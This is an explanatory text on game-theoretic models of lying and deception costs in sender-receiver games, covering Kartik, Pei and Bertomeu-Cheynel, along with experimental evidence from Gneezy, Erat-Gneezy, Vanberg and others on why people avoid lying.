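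The ignored-lie column includes −0.3 for deception, even though on Sobel's definition nobody can deceive a buyer who ignores them. This is because the formula measures how far the buyer is from the truth, and he is 0.25 away whatever she says. A modeller who wants to follow Sobel's definition can subtract from this gap the smallest gap that any message would have left, which makes the deception term zero here without changing any of her choices.

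If the buyer will ignore the message, the seller tells the truth under the unconditional cost, but under the other formulas she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A small bonus would break that tie: if she earned an extra 0.1 for saying "good" whatever the buyer did, she would lie under every other formula but stay honest under the unconditional cost.

The seller refuses to tell the helpful lie under the unconditional cost and the deception cost, but tells it under the other three. An experimenter can use this difference without knowing the size of the weights. Under either of the first two costs, the helpful lie carries the same cost as the trusted lie and earns the same sale, so sellers should tell both equally often. If they tell the helpful lie more often, something else must matter to them.

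The misleading truth separates the harm-based cost, which stays at zero here however large *c* is, from the deception cost. With a deception cost, she prefers to say "good", which is false but gives the buyer the right idea. Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo (2025), in *Deception Aversion*, report that many participants in their laboratory game lied to avoid deceiving, and estimate that 30 per cent were averse to deception.

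Social preferences and guilt lead to the same answers in all four columns. As long as the buyer gets less than he expected, an extra unit of money for him reduces her guilt by *g*, just as it would raise her payoff by *w* under social preferences. To separate the two, an experimenter has to look at payoffs above what the buyer expected. Suppose that after the helpful lie she can spend 0.3 on new tyres that raise his payoff from 0.5 to 1. With social preferences she gains 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 from his improvement and buys the tyres, whatever he expected. With guilt she keeps her money, because he expected only 0.25 and already has more. If he had expected 1, the tyres would reduce her guilt by 0.6 and she would buy them.

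### Beliefs about beliefs

The seller can't observe how much the buyer expected, so she has to act on her own estimate. Game theorists call this estimate a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what someone else believes.

Suppose she thinks the buyer is equally likely to have expected a payoff of 0, 0.5 or 1. If he ends up with −1, his average disappointment is (1 + 1.5 + 2)/3 = 1.5. If he ends up with 0, it is 0.5, and if he ends up with 1, it is 0. Raising his payoff from −1 to 0 removes 1 unit of expected disappointment, while raising it from 0 to 1 removes 0.5. Her uncertainty about what he expected makes her care more about raising his payoff when it is low. Battigalli and colleagues use this property to interpret Gneezy's 2005 experiment.

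An experimenter can't see this estimate either. A guilt-averse seller who lies to a trusting buyer may have thought he expected to be cheated, and one who tells the truth may have thought he was hopeful. Without some measure of what she thought, guilt can explain either choice. Asking her helps, but a seller who has decided to lie may persuade herself afterwards that he expected it, in which case the lie caused the belief.

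Of the other terms, an unconditional cost requires no theory of the buyer. Social preferences and the harm-based cost require the seller's forecast of what the buyer will do, which an experimenter can at least compare with what buyers actually do. A deception cost requires her forecast of what he will *believe*, so it shares much of guilt's problem. Elmshauser and colleagues make this point when they contrast the large experimental literature on lying aversion with the scarce evidence on aversion to deceiving. They designed their game to reveal deception aversion from choices, with very few assumptions about second-order beliefs.

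Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model guilt from blame, in which the seller suffers to the extent that she thinks the buyer will conclude she meant to let him down. If he never learns what was at stake, his conclusion can't depend on the stakes, so blame can't explain why she lies more readily at some stakes than at others.

### Counting one motive twice

If a modeller suspects several motives and adds a term for each to the payoff, the sum can be meaningless because some of the terms overlap so much.

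In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, for example, one can think of the listener as someone who chooses a number and loses the square of his error. His best choice is his own estimate. From the sender's point of view, his expected loss is the squared gap between his estimate and hers, plus an amount for her own uncertainty that no message can change. If she has social preferences with weight *w*, the gap lowers her payoff by *w* × gap². If she has a deception cost, the gap lowers it by (*e*/2) × gap². If she has both, the reduction is (*w* + *e*/2) × gap², and one can infer only the total weight from her messages. A sender with *w* = 1 and *e* = 2 behaves exactly like one with *w* = 2 and no deception cost.

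Bertomeu and Cheynel avoid the problem because they don't add a separate social term. But they say their deception cost can represent common goals or joint ownership, which are reasons to care about the listener's payoff. The two terms differ only when a false belief leaves the listener's payoff unchanged or raises it, as with the worn car.

The same thing can happen with simpler formulas. A harm-based cost with *c* = 0.6 and social preferences with *w* = 0.6 together give the seller 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 from the trusted lie. Either one alone with a weight of 1.2 also gives her −0.2.

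### Calling everything lying aversion

An experimenter who leaves out social preferences and fits only a lying cost would estimate that cost at 1.2 for that seller, although half of it is reluctance to see the buyer lose money. Treating the full 1.2 as "lying aversion" would overpredict how strongly she avoids lies that hurt nobody, because the part that comes from *w* does not deter those lies.

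Kerschbamer, Neururer and Gruber (2017) checked whether the two motives go together in the same people. They measured participants' social preferences, then gave them a chance to earn more by lying, sometimes at another person's expense and sometimes with no effect on anyone else. Altruists lied less than others when the lie hurt someone. When it affected nobody else, there was no evidence that they lied either less or more. This is a good reason not to use one motive as a measure of the other, though it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

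Theorists also use the labels loosely. Khalmetski (2013), in *The Hidden Value of Lying*, describes an adviser who is "averse to lying", but the adviser's cost depends on the beliefs a message induces rather than its wording. The subtitle refers to guilt, and in the terms used here the cost is closer to a deception cost. The difference affects behaviour, because Khalmetski's adviser sometimes pretends to know nothing. An adviser with an unconditional cost of lying would gain little from that, since falsely claiming ignorance is also a lie.

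### Combining the terms

When more than one motive is plausible, the modeller can give each its own term, as long as each depends on something different:

*sale + w × (buyer's payoff) − c × lie − d × gap*

The message, the buyer's beliefs and his money can vary separately, so an experimenter can in principle measure all three weights. The experimenter can start with *w* by having the seller choose between two outcomes for herself and the buyer without sending a message. False statements that nobody believes or acts on can then identify *c*. The hardest to measure is *d*, which requires messages that change the buyer's beliefs without affecting his decision or payoff. Taking all three measurements matters more than their order. *Do Liars Believe?*, a study of a sender-listener game, makes the general point that researchers cannot distinguish lying aversion, guilt and social preferences without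 measuring both beliefs and concern for others.

A seller with *w* = 0.3, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.4 is honest with a trusting buyer, because the lie gives her 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.1. None of these weights would keep her honest on its own. She also tells the truth to a buyer who ignores her. But she tells the helpful lie, which gives her 1 + 0.15 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.35. She also uses the misleading truth, because it gives her 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, while the lie that would protect the buyer gives her −0.4.

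A seller with only a harm-based cost who tells the truth when indifferent would make exactly the same choices, so we can't distinguish her from the seller with the mixture using the four cases. We could by offering the bonus of 0.1 for an ignored lie, because only the seller with the mixture would turn it down.

Simply adding the two costs may be wrong if people find a lie that deceives worse than the sum of its parts. Bertomeu and Cheynel begin with separate terms for lying and deceiving, so that any link between the two comes from how the players behave and not from an assumption about preferences. They then add a term that raises the penalty when a message is both untrue and deceptive. Pei's harm-based cost is similar, but it depends on the buyer's monetary loss instead of his beliefs. It is no longer double counting when the social preference is measured separately. Each unit of money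 the buyer loses then lowers the seller's payoff by *w* + *c* if he loses it because she lied to him, and by *w* if he loses it in some other way. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Kartik and Hurkens suggest the extreme alternative that some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the resulting outcome. This amounts to a social preference plus a lying cost of either zero or infinity.

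Even terms that are separate in the formula can affect each other through the listener's expectations. Battigalli and colleagues point out that if people commonly believe that some senders dislike lying, listeners will expect to do better. Suppose a lie leaves the listener with $5. If he expected $5, a guilt-averse sender feels no guilt. If he expected $12 because he has met many honest senders, the same lie disappoints him by $7. So a guilt-averse sender who doesn't mind making false statements may still tell the truth because other senders dislike lying.

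## Solving the game under each kind of cost

In the examples so far, the seller knew how the buyer would react. In equilibrium, the buyer's reaction has to make sense given what sellers do, and the two costs then lead to different outcomes even in the simplest car sale.

Take one good car in four again, and suppose that every seller has a *c* of 0.4. Under the unconditional cost, there is only one equilibrium. A third of the sellers with bad cars say "good", and a buyer who hears the word buys 40 per cent of the time. Half of the cars described as good are then bad, so the buyer breaks even on average and is indifferent between buying and not buying. The seller of a bad car is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, since 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 = 0. Buyers can't ignore what sellers say in equilibrium, because the seller of a bad car would then lose 0.4 by lying and gain nothing, so she would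 admit the truth and only good cars would be called "good". Nor can buyers always trust the word, because every seller of a bad car would then use it.

Under the harm-based cost, a lie that works with probability *q* gives the seller *q* − 0.4*q* = 0.6*q*. This is positive however small *q* is, so if buyers ever bought on the word "good", every seller of a bad car would say it. As with ruthless sellers, no cars are sold. The two costs looked identical with a trusting buyer, but here 40 per cent of the good cars are sold under the cost of a false statement and none under the harm-based cost.

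### Inflated language

The seller of a car has only one possible lie, but a financial analyst who knows what a share is worth can exaggerate its value by any amount. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows what happens when exaggeration has a cost.

Let *x* be the true value, *m* the value the analyst announces and *a* the investor's action. The investor wants *a* to equal his best estimate of *x*. The analyst wants it to be higher by *b*, and her payoff is

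*−(a − x − b)² − k × (m − x)²*

The second term is an unconditional lying cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration. Suppose for now that *x* can be any number.

To find an equilibrium, guess that analysts always overstate by the same amount *d*, and that investors know this and subtract it. The investor then ends up with *a* = *x*, which is *b* below what the analyst wants. If she announces slightly more, his action rises by the same small amount, and she gains at a rate of 2*b*. Her lying cost rises at a rate of 2*kd*. She has no reason to change her announcement when the two are equal, which happens when

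*d = b/k*

With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, every analyst overstates by 2. If the share is worth 10, she says 12, and the investor acts on 10. If she said 12.1, he would act on 10.1. Her loss on the first term would fall by 0.19, but her lying cost would rise by 0.205. If she truthfully said 10, he would still subtract 2 and act on 8. She would avoid the lying cost of 2, but her loss on the first term would rise from 1 to 9.

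Every analyst lies in this equilibrium, but the investor always learns the exact value, so no one is deceived. (On Sobel's definition, a message can deceive only if another one would have brought the listener closer to the truth.) An experimenter who only counted lies might conclude that analysts don't mind lying. The size of the lie is more informative. If the experimenter knows *b* and the investors are rational, they can infer from an overstatement of 2 that *k* is *b*/2.

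The analyst's exaggeration gives her a total lying cost of *k* × (*b*/*k*)² = *b*²/*k*, but she gets the same action that she would get if everyone were honest and investors knew it. A lower *k* raises her total cost because she exaggerates more. If *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, she overstates by 10 and her total lying cost rises from 2 to 10.

The result changes a little because a share price can't fall below zero. Kartik and colleagues focus on the equilibrium in which an analyst with a worthless share tells the truth, since investors can't value the share any lower. In this equilibrium, the exaggeration grows with the share's value and approaches *b*/*k*. With the same numbers, an analyst overstates by 1 when the share is worth about 0.39 and by 1.8 when it is worth about 2.8.

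The same inflation can arise among analysts who don't mind lying. Suppose that a fraction α of investors take every announcement literally and the analyst cares about the average response. She then overstates by *b*/α. If one investor in ten is naive and *b* is 1, she announces 20 for a share worth 10. The nine sophisticated investors act on 10 and the naive one acts on 20, so the average is 11, as she wanted. This analyst deceives the naive investors, and the fewer of them there are, the more each one loses. Her announcements are the same as those of an analyst with a *k* of 0.1 who faces only sophisticated investors, so an experimenter can't tell the two apart without also knowing how investors interpret the messages.

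### A cost on false beliefs instead of false words

Now remove the lying cost and give the analyst a deception cost of weight *e* that grows with the square of the gap between the investor's estimate and the truth. The investor acts on his estimate, so *a* stands for both, and her payoff becomes

*−(a − x − b)² − e × (a − x)²*

The announcement *m* has disappeared from the formula. Completing the square turns the payoff into

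*−(1 + e) × (a − x − b/(1 + e))² − a constant*

Neither the constant nor the factor 1 + *e* affects her choices, so she behaves exactly like an analyst with no deception cost who wants the action to be *b*/(1 + *e*) too high instead of *b*. The game is therefore ordinary cheap talk with a smaller conflict of interest.

Full revelation now fails, however large *e* is. If the investor learned the exact truth from every message, the gap between his estimate and the truth would be zero, and a squared cost rises slowly from zero. The analyst would then gain by pushing his estimate up slightly, so he couldn't rely on her messages to reveal the exact truth. Under the lying cost, she was already exaggerating, so any further exaggeration added substantially to her cost.

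This result depends on squaring the gap. If the deception cost were *d* times the gap, the first small distortion would add *d* per unit to the sender's deception cost and gain her 2*b* per unit, so any *d* of at least 2*b* would make full revelation possible. Squaring the gap to make the algebra easier therefore also rules out full revelation.

In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, a sender who can't reveal the exact state may still reveal roughly where it is. If *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, her messages divide this range into intervals, each longer than the one below it by four times her bias. The intervals have to lengthen because a sender on the boundary between two of them must be indifferent between their messages, although she prefers higher actions than the receiver does. *N* intervals therefore fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1) × bias is less than 1.

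With *b* = 0.2 and no deception cost, two intervals fit because 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 is less than 1, but three don't because 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 is more than 1. The boundary is at 0.1, so the investor learns only whether the value is in the bottom tenth. With *e* = 3, the effective bias drops to 0.05 and three intervals fit, because 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. The boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The investor's average squared error falls from 0.061 to 0.016, compared with 0.083 if he learned nothing.

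The deception cost greatly improves communication in this example, but it doesn't determine the wording. The three messages could be "low", "middle" and "high", or the same words in reverse, as long as investors understood the code. A babbling equilibrium also remains, since an analyst who can't change anyone's beliefs has no deception cost to avoid. An unconditional cost rules out both the reversed code and, as in the car sale, a market that ignores honest messages.

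### What happens when there is a highest state

Full revelation under a lying cost depends on senders always having a higher value to announce. If values run only from 0 to 1, an analyst whose share is worth 1 has nothing higher to announce. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that full revelation is then impossible at any finite lying cost, provided the lying cost is lowest for a true statement. Senders with low states still overstate by different amounts and reveal their states. Those with high states pool, meaning they all send the same top message, or split into a few groups if the language has several ways to claim the highest value.

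The boundary between the two groups is where a sender is indifferent. Revealing herself gives her an accurate but disappointing response. Joining the pool means telling a bigger lie, but the listener then treats her as an average member of the pool. With states spread evenly from 0 to 1, *b* = 0.2 and the squared costs used above, the boundary comes out as follows:

| Lying cost *k* | States the listener learns exactly | States that all claim to be 1 |
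| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.21 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.73 | 0.73 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.97 | 0.97 to 1 |

When lies are very expensive, nearly everyone is nearly honest. As they become cheap, more and more senders crowd at the top.

Even a moderate lying cost can make messages very informative. With *k* = 1, the listener's average squared error is about 0.0017. A deception cost with the same weight, *e* = 1, allows only two intervals and leaves an error of 0.031. When interests conflict more, at *b* = 0.3, plain cheap talk conveys no information, but with a lying cost of 1, messages still reveal every state up to about 0.6.

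Kartik first assumes that senders must name an exact state, then extends the main results to the case where they can make vague statements or say nothing at no cost. This extension matters for a modeller because people who dislike lying can often keep quiet.

### A seller with a record to protect

Sellers often deal with many buyers, and later buyers can see whether earlier ones got good advice. Pei models this in the 2020 draft that the two cost formulas for the car sale came from. One very patient seller meets a new buyer each day. Each buyer sees the whole record, including what she said about past cars and how good they were, but doesn't know her *c*.

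Suppose that three cars in ten are good and that her *c* is either 0.8 or 0.2. Either kind of seller would lie to a buyer who trusted her. If she were honest every day and buyers believed her, she would sell only the good cars and average 0.3. She could do better if she could commit to lying about three in every seven bad cars. Buyers would still be just willing to buy, and with a *c* of 0.2 she would average 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54, which she can't get without some way to commit.

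If buyers knew her *c*, she couldn't average more than 0.3. They would buy a car she called "good" only if she sometimes admitted that a car was bad, and she would admit that only if she did at least as well as by lying. She would therefore lose nothing by admitting it every time, and then she could sell only good cars.

Private information about *c* helps the seller who minds lying less. She can pass for the more scrupulous seller, build up trust and then exploit it by lying. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, buyers start out trusting and both kinds of seller sometimes lie. The seller's reputation improves when she admits that a car is bad and suffers when she lies. Eventually she runs out of opportunities to lie to trusting buyers.

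To see how much she can gain, sort the days into three kinds. On an honest day, she tells the truth and the buyer trusts her. On a profitable day, she calls whatever car she has "good" and the buyer trusts her. On a wasted day, she again calls it "good", but the buyer ignores her. These are her average payoffs per day:

| Kind of day | Seller with *c* = 0.8 | Seller with *c* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
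| Honest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Profitable | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Wasted, unconditional cost | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| Wasted, harm-based cost | 0 | 0 |

Two conditions limit how many profitable days she can have. Buyers who study her record learn to predict her, so at most three in seven of the days on which they trust her can be profitable. If more were, a car described as good would more often be bad than good.

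The other condition comes from the seller with a *c* of 0.8. She can't average more than 0.3, because there is nobody more trustworthy for her to imitate. She could copy the other seller, so copying mustn't give her an average above 0.3. If she did, each profitable day would give her 0.14 more than an honest one, so the equilibrium has to include enough wasted days to cancel this gain.

Under the unconditional cost, a wasted day loses her the 0.30 she would have made from selling good cars, and she also incurs a lying cost of 0.56 even though nobody believes her lies. The total loss of 0.86 cancels the gain from about six profitable days. Under the harm-based cost, a lie that nobody believes has no cost, so she loses only the 0.30, which cancels the gain from about two profitable days.

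Combining the two conditions gives the best long-run outcome for the seller with a *c* of 0.2:

| | Unconditional cost | Harm-based cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest days | 53.4% | 47.6% |
| Profitable days | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| Wasted days | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| Her average payoff | 0.496 | 0.45 |

She does better under the unconditional cost, which applies even to ignored lies. She bears this cost too, but it hurts the scrupulous seller more. A wasted day sets her back by 0.44 and the scrupulous seller by 0.86. Under the harm-based cost, a wasted day sets each of them back by 0.30. This does little to deter the scrupulous seller from copying her, so she has to put up with many more wasted days.

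With *p* for the chance of a good car, *c*₁ for the higher lying cost and *c*₂ for her own, Pei's two theorems on payoffs give the general results:

- unconditional cost: *p* × [1 + (*c*₁ − *c*₂) / (2*p* + *c*₁(1 − 2*p*))]
- harm-based cost: *p* × (2 − *c*₂) / (2 − *c*₁)

These formulas give the same 0.496 and 0.45. But under the unconditional cost, the draft's shares for the three kinds of day don't fit its own payoff formula. With those shares, 9.7 per cent of days would be wasted and she would get only 0.474. They appear to include the lying cost on a wasted day but omit the good cars she fails to sell. The published version, *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023), keeps the correct payoff formula but repeats the mismatched shares. The correct shares can be derived from the two conditions.

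Pei concludes that the main results still hold when the kind of cost changes. As the scrupulous seller's *c* approaches 1, both formulas approach the 0.54 that the other seller could get by binding herself. They differ most when even the most scrupulous seller is fairly easy to tempt.

These payoffs are upper limits, and I wouldn't treat them as predictions, because the same game has many worse equilibria. The best equilibrium also requires the seller to tell lies that buyers ignore on wasted days, because their later trust depends on her following the pattern. With an unconditional cost of lying, she would prefer to tell those buyers the truth.

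The least scrupulous sellers can end up worse off if buyers think the seller might be extremely honest. Suppose first that there is only one type of seller who would never lie to a trusting buyer, meaning one with a *c* above 1. If her *c* is no more than 2, the less scrupulous sellers can reach the full payoff from binding themselves, because she lies now and then in equilibrium and gives them cover. If her *c* is 1.5, for example, she has to accept an average payoff of no more than 0.15 to give them full cover. But if buyers think the seller might also have a *c* of 5, the seller with a *c* of 1.5 can guarantee herself at least 0.175 by imitating that even more honest type, so she will no longer accept 0.15. Pei adds in the published version that this problem goes away if sellers can also send a message with no literal meaning, which they can use at the start to reveal which group they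 belong to.

### Both costs when the language is imperfect

In all these games, a truthful message was also the most informative one, as long as the listener took it literally. Bertomeu and Cheynel drop this assumption in *Truth and Deception*. In their résumé example, the applicant's ability is *s* and the truthful report is *s* + *x*, where *x* is the amount by which her grades overstate or understate her ability. She knows *x* and the employer doesn't, so he learns more about her ability if she lies to correct for *x*.

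The applicant wants the employer's estimate of her to be as high as possible. She pays *c*/2 times the squared distance between her report and *s* + *x*, and *e*/2 times the squared gap between the employer's estimate and her own. Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which reports and estimates follow straight lines. Let β be the amount by which the employer's estimate rises when the report rises by 1. If the applicant knows her ability exactly, and ability and language error both have a variance of 1, their equation for β becomes

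*eβ² + (2c − e)β − c = 0*

With *c* = *e* = 1 this is β² + β − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is 0.618. The other quantities follow from β. The average overstatement, for instance, is β/*c*, because a slightly higher report raises the employer's estimate at a rate of β, and the lying cost has to rise at the same rate to stop her from going further. Here are the results for five pairs of costs:

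| *c* | *e* | β | Average overstatement | Share of the language error in the report | Uncertainty left | Applicant's average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 72% | 28% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 93% | 44% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 28% | 5% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 11% | 1% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 0.01% | 49 |

The first three rows show that the two costs have opposite effects. When the lying cost rises from 1 to 4, the applicant exaggerates much less, but she also sticks more closely to her grades, including their errors. The employer is left with 44 per cent of his original uncertainty instead of 28 per cent. When the deception cost rises to 4 instead, she removes most of the language error from her report, and he learns almost everything. He responds more strongly to her report because it is more reliable, which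 gives her a greater incentive to exaggerate. The deception cost does not deter her, because the employer expects the average exaggeration and subtracts it.

The paper's most surprising result is that the employer comes to learn everything as the lying cost shrinks towards zero with the deception cost held fixed. The last two rows approach this limit. The applicant has little reason left to repeat the errors in her grades, but the small remaining lying cost still ties her report to a scale that he can decode. Her exaggeration and her total cost both grow without limit. When the lying cost is exactly zero, nothing ties her report to that scale and she would always want to exaggerate more. The only straight-line equilibrium left is babbling, though she could still communicate in intervals as in ordinary cheap talk.

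Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking this limit literally, because a sender in that position would probably refuse to communicate. The limit also requires that reports have no ceiling. An applicant can't claim grades 99 points above the top mark, and if there is a highest possible report, small lying costs would lead applicants to crowd at the top, as in Kartik's model. A more practical way to approach full information is to raise the deception cost and keep a moderate lying cost. In this example, the best lying cost for doing so is 1, and the applicant's average cost then approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

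The extra penalty for reports that are both untrue and deceptive multiplies the lie by the deception. If this is the only penalty, the applicant passes on exactly half of the language error, however severe the penalty is. The employer is left with about 15 per cent of his uncertainty, compared with 50 per cent under a lying cost alone. The product turns negative when an overstated report leaves the employer with too low an estimate, so the formula would then reward the applicant for lying. Bertomeu and Cheynel treat the formula as shorthand for punishing harmless lies less severely and don't propose actually giving such rewards.

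## Testing whether people mind the lie or the listener's loss

An experimenter can separate the two costs by keeping everyone's payoffs the same and changing whether the sender has to lie to get them, or by keeping the lie the same and changing how much the listener loses from it. Uri Gneezy did both in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), and much of the later work is a debate about how to interpret his results.

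### Gneezy's three treatments

In Gneezy's experiment, the listener chose between two options, A and B, without ever learning what either one paid. The sender knew the payments and sent one of two messages: "Option A will earn you more money than option B", or the same sentence with the letters swapped. Option B always paid the sender more and option A always paid the listener more, so recommending B was a lie. Listeners followed the recommendation about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as senders expected.

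In the control, one person simply chose between the same two options and the other had no decision to make. Gneezy carried out the choice with a probability of 80 per cent, so that choosing B was about as effective as recommending it. These are the payments and results, as Battigalli and colleagues report them, with one column added:

| Treatment | A pays sender, listener | B pays sender, listener | Senders who lied | Choosers who took B | Lying rate ÷ choosing rate |
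| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| 2 | $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| 3 | $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 91% | 57% |

In every row, fewer people lied to get option B than chose it when they didn't need to lie. If people cared only about who got how much, the two rates would have been about equal. Gneezy concluded that people care about others and also dislike lying.

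In the first two rows, the sender's gain stays at $1, but the listener's loss rises from $1 to $10 and the lying rate drops by half. He also inferred from this that a fixed cost of lying can't explain the drop on its own, because the lie and the sender's gain are the same in both rows.

### Two kinds of people

Kartik and Hurkens agree that some people dislike lying, but they doubt that the dislike grows with the harm. A sender who would rather see the listener get $15 has no reason to recommend B, however she feels about lying. If senders had the same preferences as the choosers, 66 per cent of them preferred B in the first treatment and 42 per cent in the second. The last column of the table therefore gives the estimated share of tempted senders (those who preferred B) who lied. That share varies much less than the lying rate among all senders.

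Kartik and Hurkens hypothesise that some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome. If half the population were of each type, the lying rates would be half the choosing rates, or 33, 21 and 46 per cent. The actual rates were 36, 17 and 52 per cent. They show that Gneezy's data are consistent with the hypothesis, and they couldn't reject it in their new experiments either. On this account, lying fell in the second treatment because fewer people wanted the outcome.

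Their argument shows that Gneezy's data don't require a harm-based cost, but it doesn't rule one out. Suppose a lie costs the sender *c* for every dollar the listener loses. In the first treatment she gains 1 at a cost of *c*, and in the third she gains 10 at a cost of 10*c*, so the cost should deter the same people in both. In the second she gains 1 at a cost of 10*c*, which should deter more people. The shares of 55, 40 and 57 per cent fit this pattern, although the lower share in the second treatment could also be due to chance.

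Dividing one observed rate by another also means that the modeller does not need the right formula for social preferences. A fixed weight *w* on the other person's money, for example, would not fit the data. The sender's gain and the listener's loss are both ten times larger in the third treatment than in the first, so a fixed weight predicts that the same people would take B in both, but 66 per cent took it in the first and 91 per cent in the third.

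Guilt could also explain the results. Battigalli and colleagues assume that a sender lies if her gain is more than *g* times the extra disappointment she expects to cause. Suppose she thinks the listener was equally likely to expect any amount from $0 to $20. On average, getting $5 would then disappoint him by $5.63, getting $6 by $4.90 and getting $15 by $0.63. A successful lie therefore adds about $0.73 to his disappointment in the first treatment and $5 in the other two. The sender lies if her *g* is below 1.38 in the first treatment, 0.2 in the second and 2 in the third. More people fall below a higher threshold, so lying should be rarest in the second treatment and most common in the third, as it was.

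The range of $0 to $20 is only an example. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the order is the same for any smooth spread of possible expectations that reaches above $15, as long as the sender thinks the listener will probably follow her advice.

Getting the order right isn't a demanding test, since the choosers' rates have the same order. It is harder to explain with guilt why people took B more often than they lied for it, because a passive recipient can be disappointed too. To explain the gap, Battigalli and colleagues reintroduce a dislike of lying for some senders.

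### Do people have a price?

If people come in two kinds, a small change in the price of honesty shouldn't affect anyone. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested this with 261 participants, mostly students of economics, finance and psychology in Zurich. Each played a chief executive whose company had earned 31 cents a share, while the market expected 35. Announcing 35 cents was legal and always paid 1.50 Swiss francs. Announcing 31 cents paid between 0.30 and 1.50 francs, depending on the question. A computer played the market and accepted whatever the participant announced, so no listener could lose money or see through the lie.

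A selfish person would announce 35 cents whenever it paid more, but 32 per cent of the participants told the truth. That share fell as honesty cost them more money. This contradicts the view that everyone is either incorruptible or indifferent to lying, and suggests that many people's aversion to lying is somewhere in between. A measure of how far participants held truthfulness to be a protected value, one that people refuse to trade for other things, helped to predict who lied, but measures of how much they tried to impress others or deceived themselves did not.

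Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, gave a version of the same task to students in Siena. Of the 143 who answered consistently, 17 told the truth even when it cost them 1.20 euros, the highest price on offer. Another 69 lied as soon as honesty cost them anything, and 25 of these lied even when honesty was free. The two-type model does not account for the remaining 57, or 40 per cent, who paid at least 30 cents to tell the truth but started lying before the price reached 1.20 euros.

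The sums are very small, and participants who see five prices in a row may feel prompted to change their answer somewhere along the list. The results count against Kartik and Hurkens's claim that a lying cost is all or nothing, but because they concern only the sender's own gain, they don't show whether the cost depends on the harm to the listener.

### Lies that help the listener

A white lie leaves the listener better off, so social preferences, guilt and a harm-based cost give the sender no reason to avoid it. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, used such lies to look for people who mind the false statement itself. They told each sender that a die had come up 2. The sender sent a message naming a number from 1 to 6, and the listener, who knew neither the roll nor the payments, then picked a number. Both players got $20 if the listener picked 2 and $30 if he picked any other number.

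Erat and Gneezy gave senders the chance to tell a lie that would make both players richer if believed, but 35 per cent told the truth. They took this as evidence of a pure aversion to lying. They also offered senders altruistic white lies, which cost the sender a little and helped the listener a lot. Some senders told these lies, so for them the listener's gain outweighed both their own loss and any dislike of lying.

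The first conclusion depends on what senders thought the listener would do. Suppose the listener follows the message with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other five numbers at random. He then picks the right number with probability *p* after a true message and (1 − *p*)/5 after a false one. Telling the truth therefore costs the sender money on average only if *p* is above one in six. A sender who thinks the listener is less likely than that to follow her message can expect to earn more by telling the truth.

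Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?* (2017), repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and then asked them what they had expected. Thirty-two (30 per cent) told the truth, close to the original result. But 24 of the 32 thought the listener would choose a number other than the one they had sent, and 19 of those 24 said they had picked their message to earn the most. Vanberg estimates that between 6 and 16 per cent of the senders behaved as if they disliked lying itself.

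He did not pay senders for accurate answers to these questions, and he asked them only after they had chosen. He points out, though, that people who hate lying are unlikely to have lied on the questionnaire about why they told the truth.

Vanberg then designed a game in which senders could be confident that the listener would follow their message. He called the two players a team and told both that they would always earn the same amount. Each pair played eight rounds and swapped roles halfway through. In some rounds a right guess paid each player 12 euros and a wrong guess 6, and in other rounds it was the reverse. Only the sender knew which payoffs applied. In 72 rounds senders could expect a lie to raise both players' earnings, and they lied every time. In an earlier version with 40 participants, listeners could announce in advance that they would follow the message. Every sender whose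 partner promised to follow told the truth when that paid more and lied when lying paid more.

These results show little sign of Kantians, who would refuse to lie whatever the gain. They are weaker evidence against a finite lying cost, because Vanberg paid only one round in eight. A lie that gained each player 6 euros therefore raised each one's expected earnings by 0.75 euros, and someone with a lying cost of 50 cents would have told it. But 12 per cent of the Siena students gave up 1.20 euros to avoid a false report that affected nobody else. If Vanberg's participants were similar, about nine of the 76 should have had a lying cost that high, and some of them should have refused to lie.

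The cost of lying may shrink when the lie serves the person who hears it, or the senders may not have thought they were lying. To a teammate who knows that both players want the same thing, "The number rolled is 4" may mean "choose 4". If both players treat the message as advice, it is a poor test of the cost of making a false statement.

Vanberg's result is also unusual. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2021) reviewed thirteen studies, ten of which found an aversion to lies that help both sides. Five of the thirteen found that people are less averse to these lies than to selfish ones, four found that they aren't, and four made no comparison.

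Cartwright and her co-authors also ran an experiment in which one participant wrote down guesses for ten coin tosses, and another tossed the coin and marked the guesses. In one version, a correct guess paid both of them. In the other, a correct guess paid only the guesser, and a wrong guess paid the marker. An honest marker would report five results in his own favour on average. British markers reported 5.8 when exaggeration helped the guesser and 5.4 when it hurt him, and Chinese markers reported 6.1 and 5.9. The differences were not statistically significant. Most people seem to have lied a little whether it helped or hurt the guesser.

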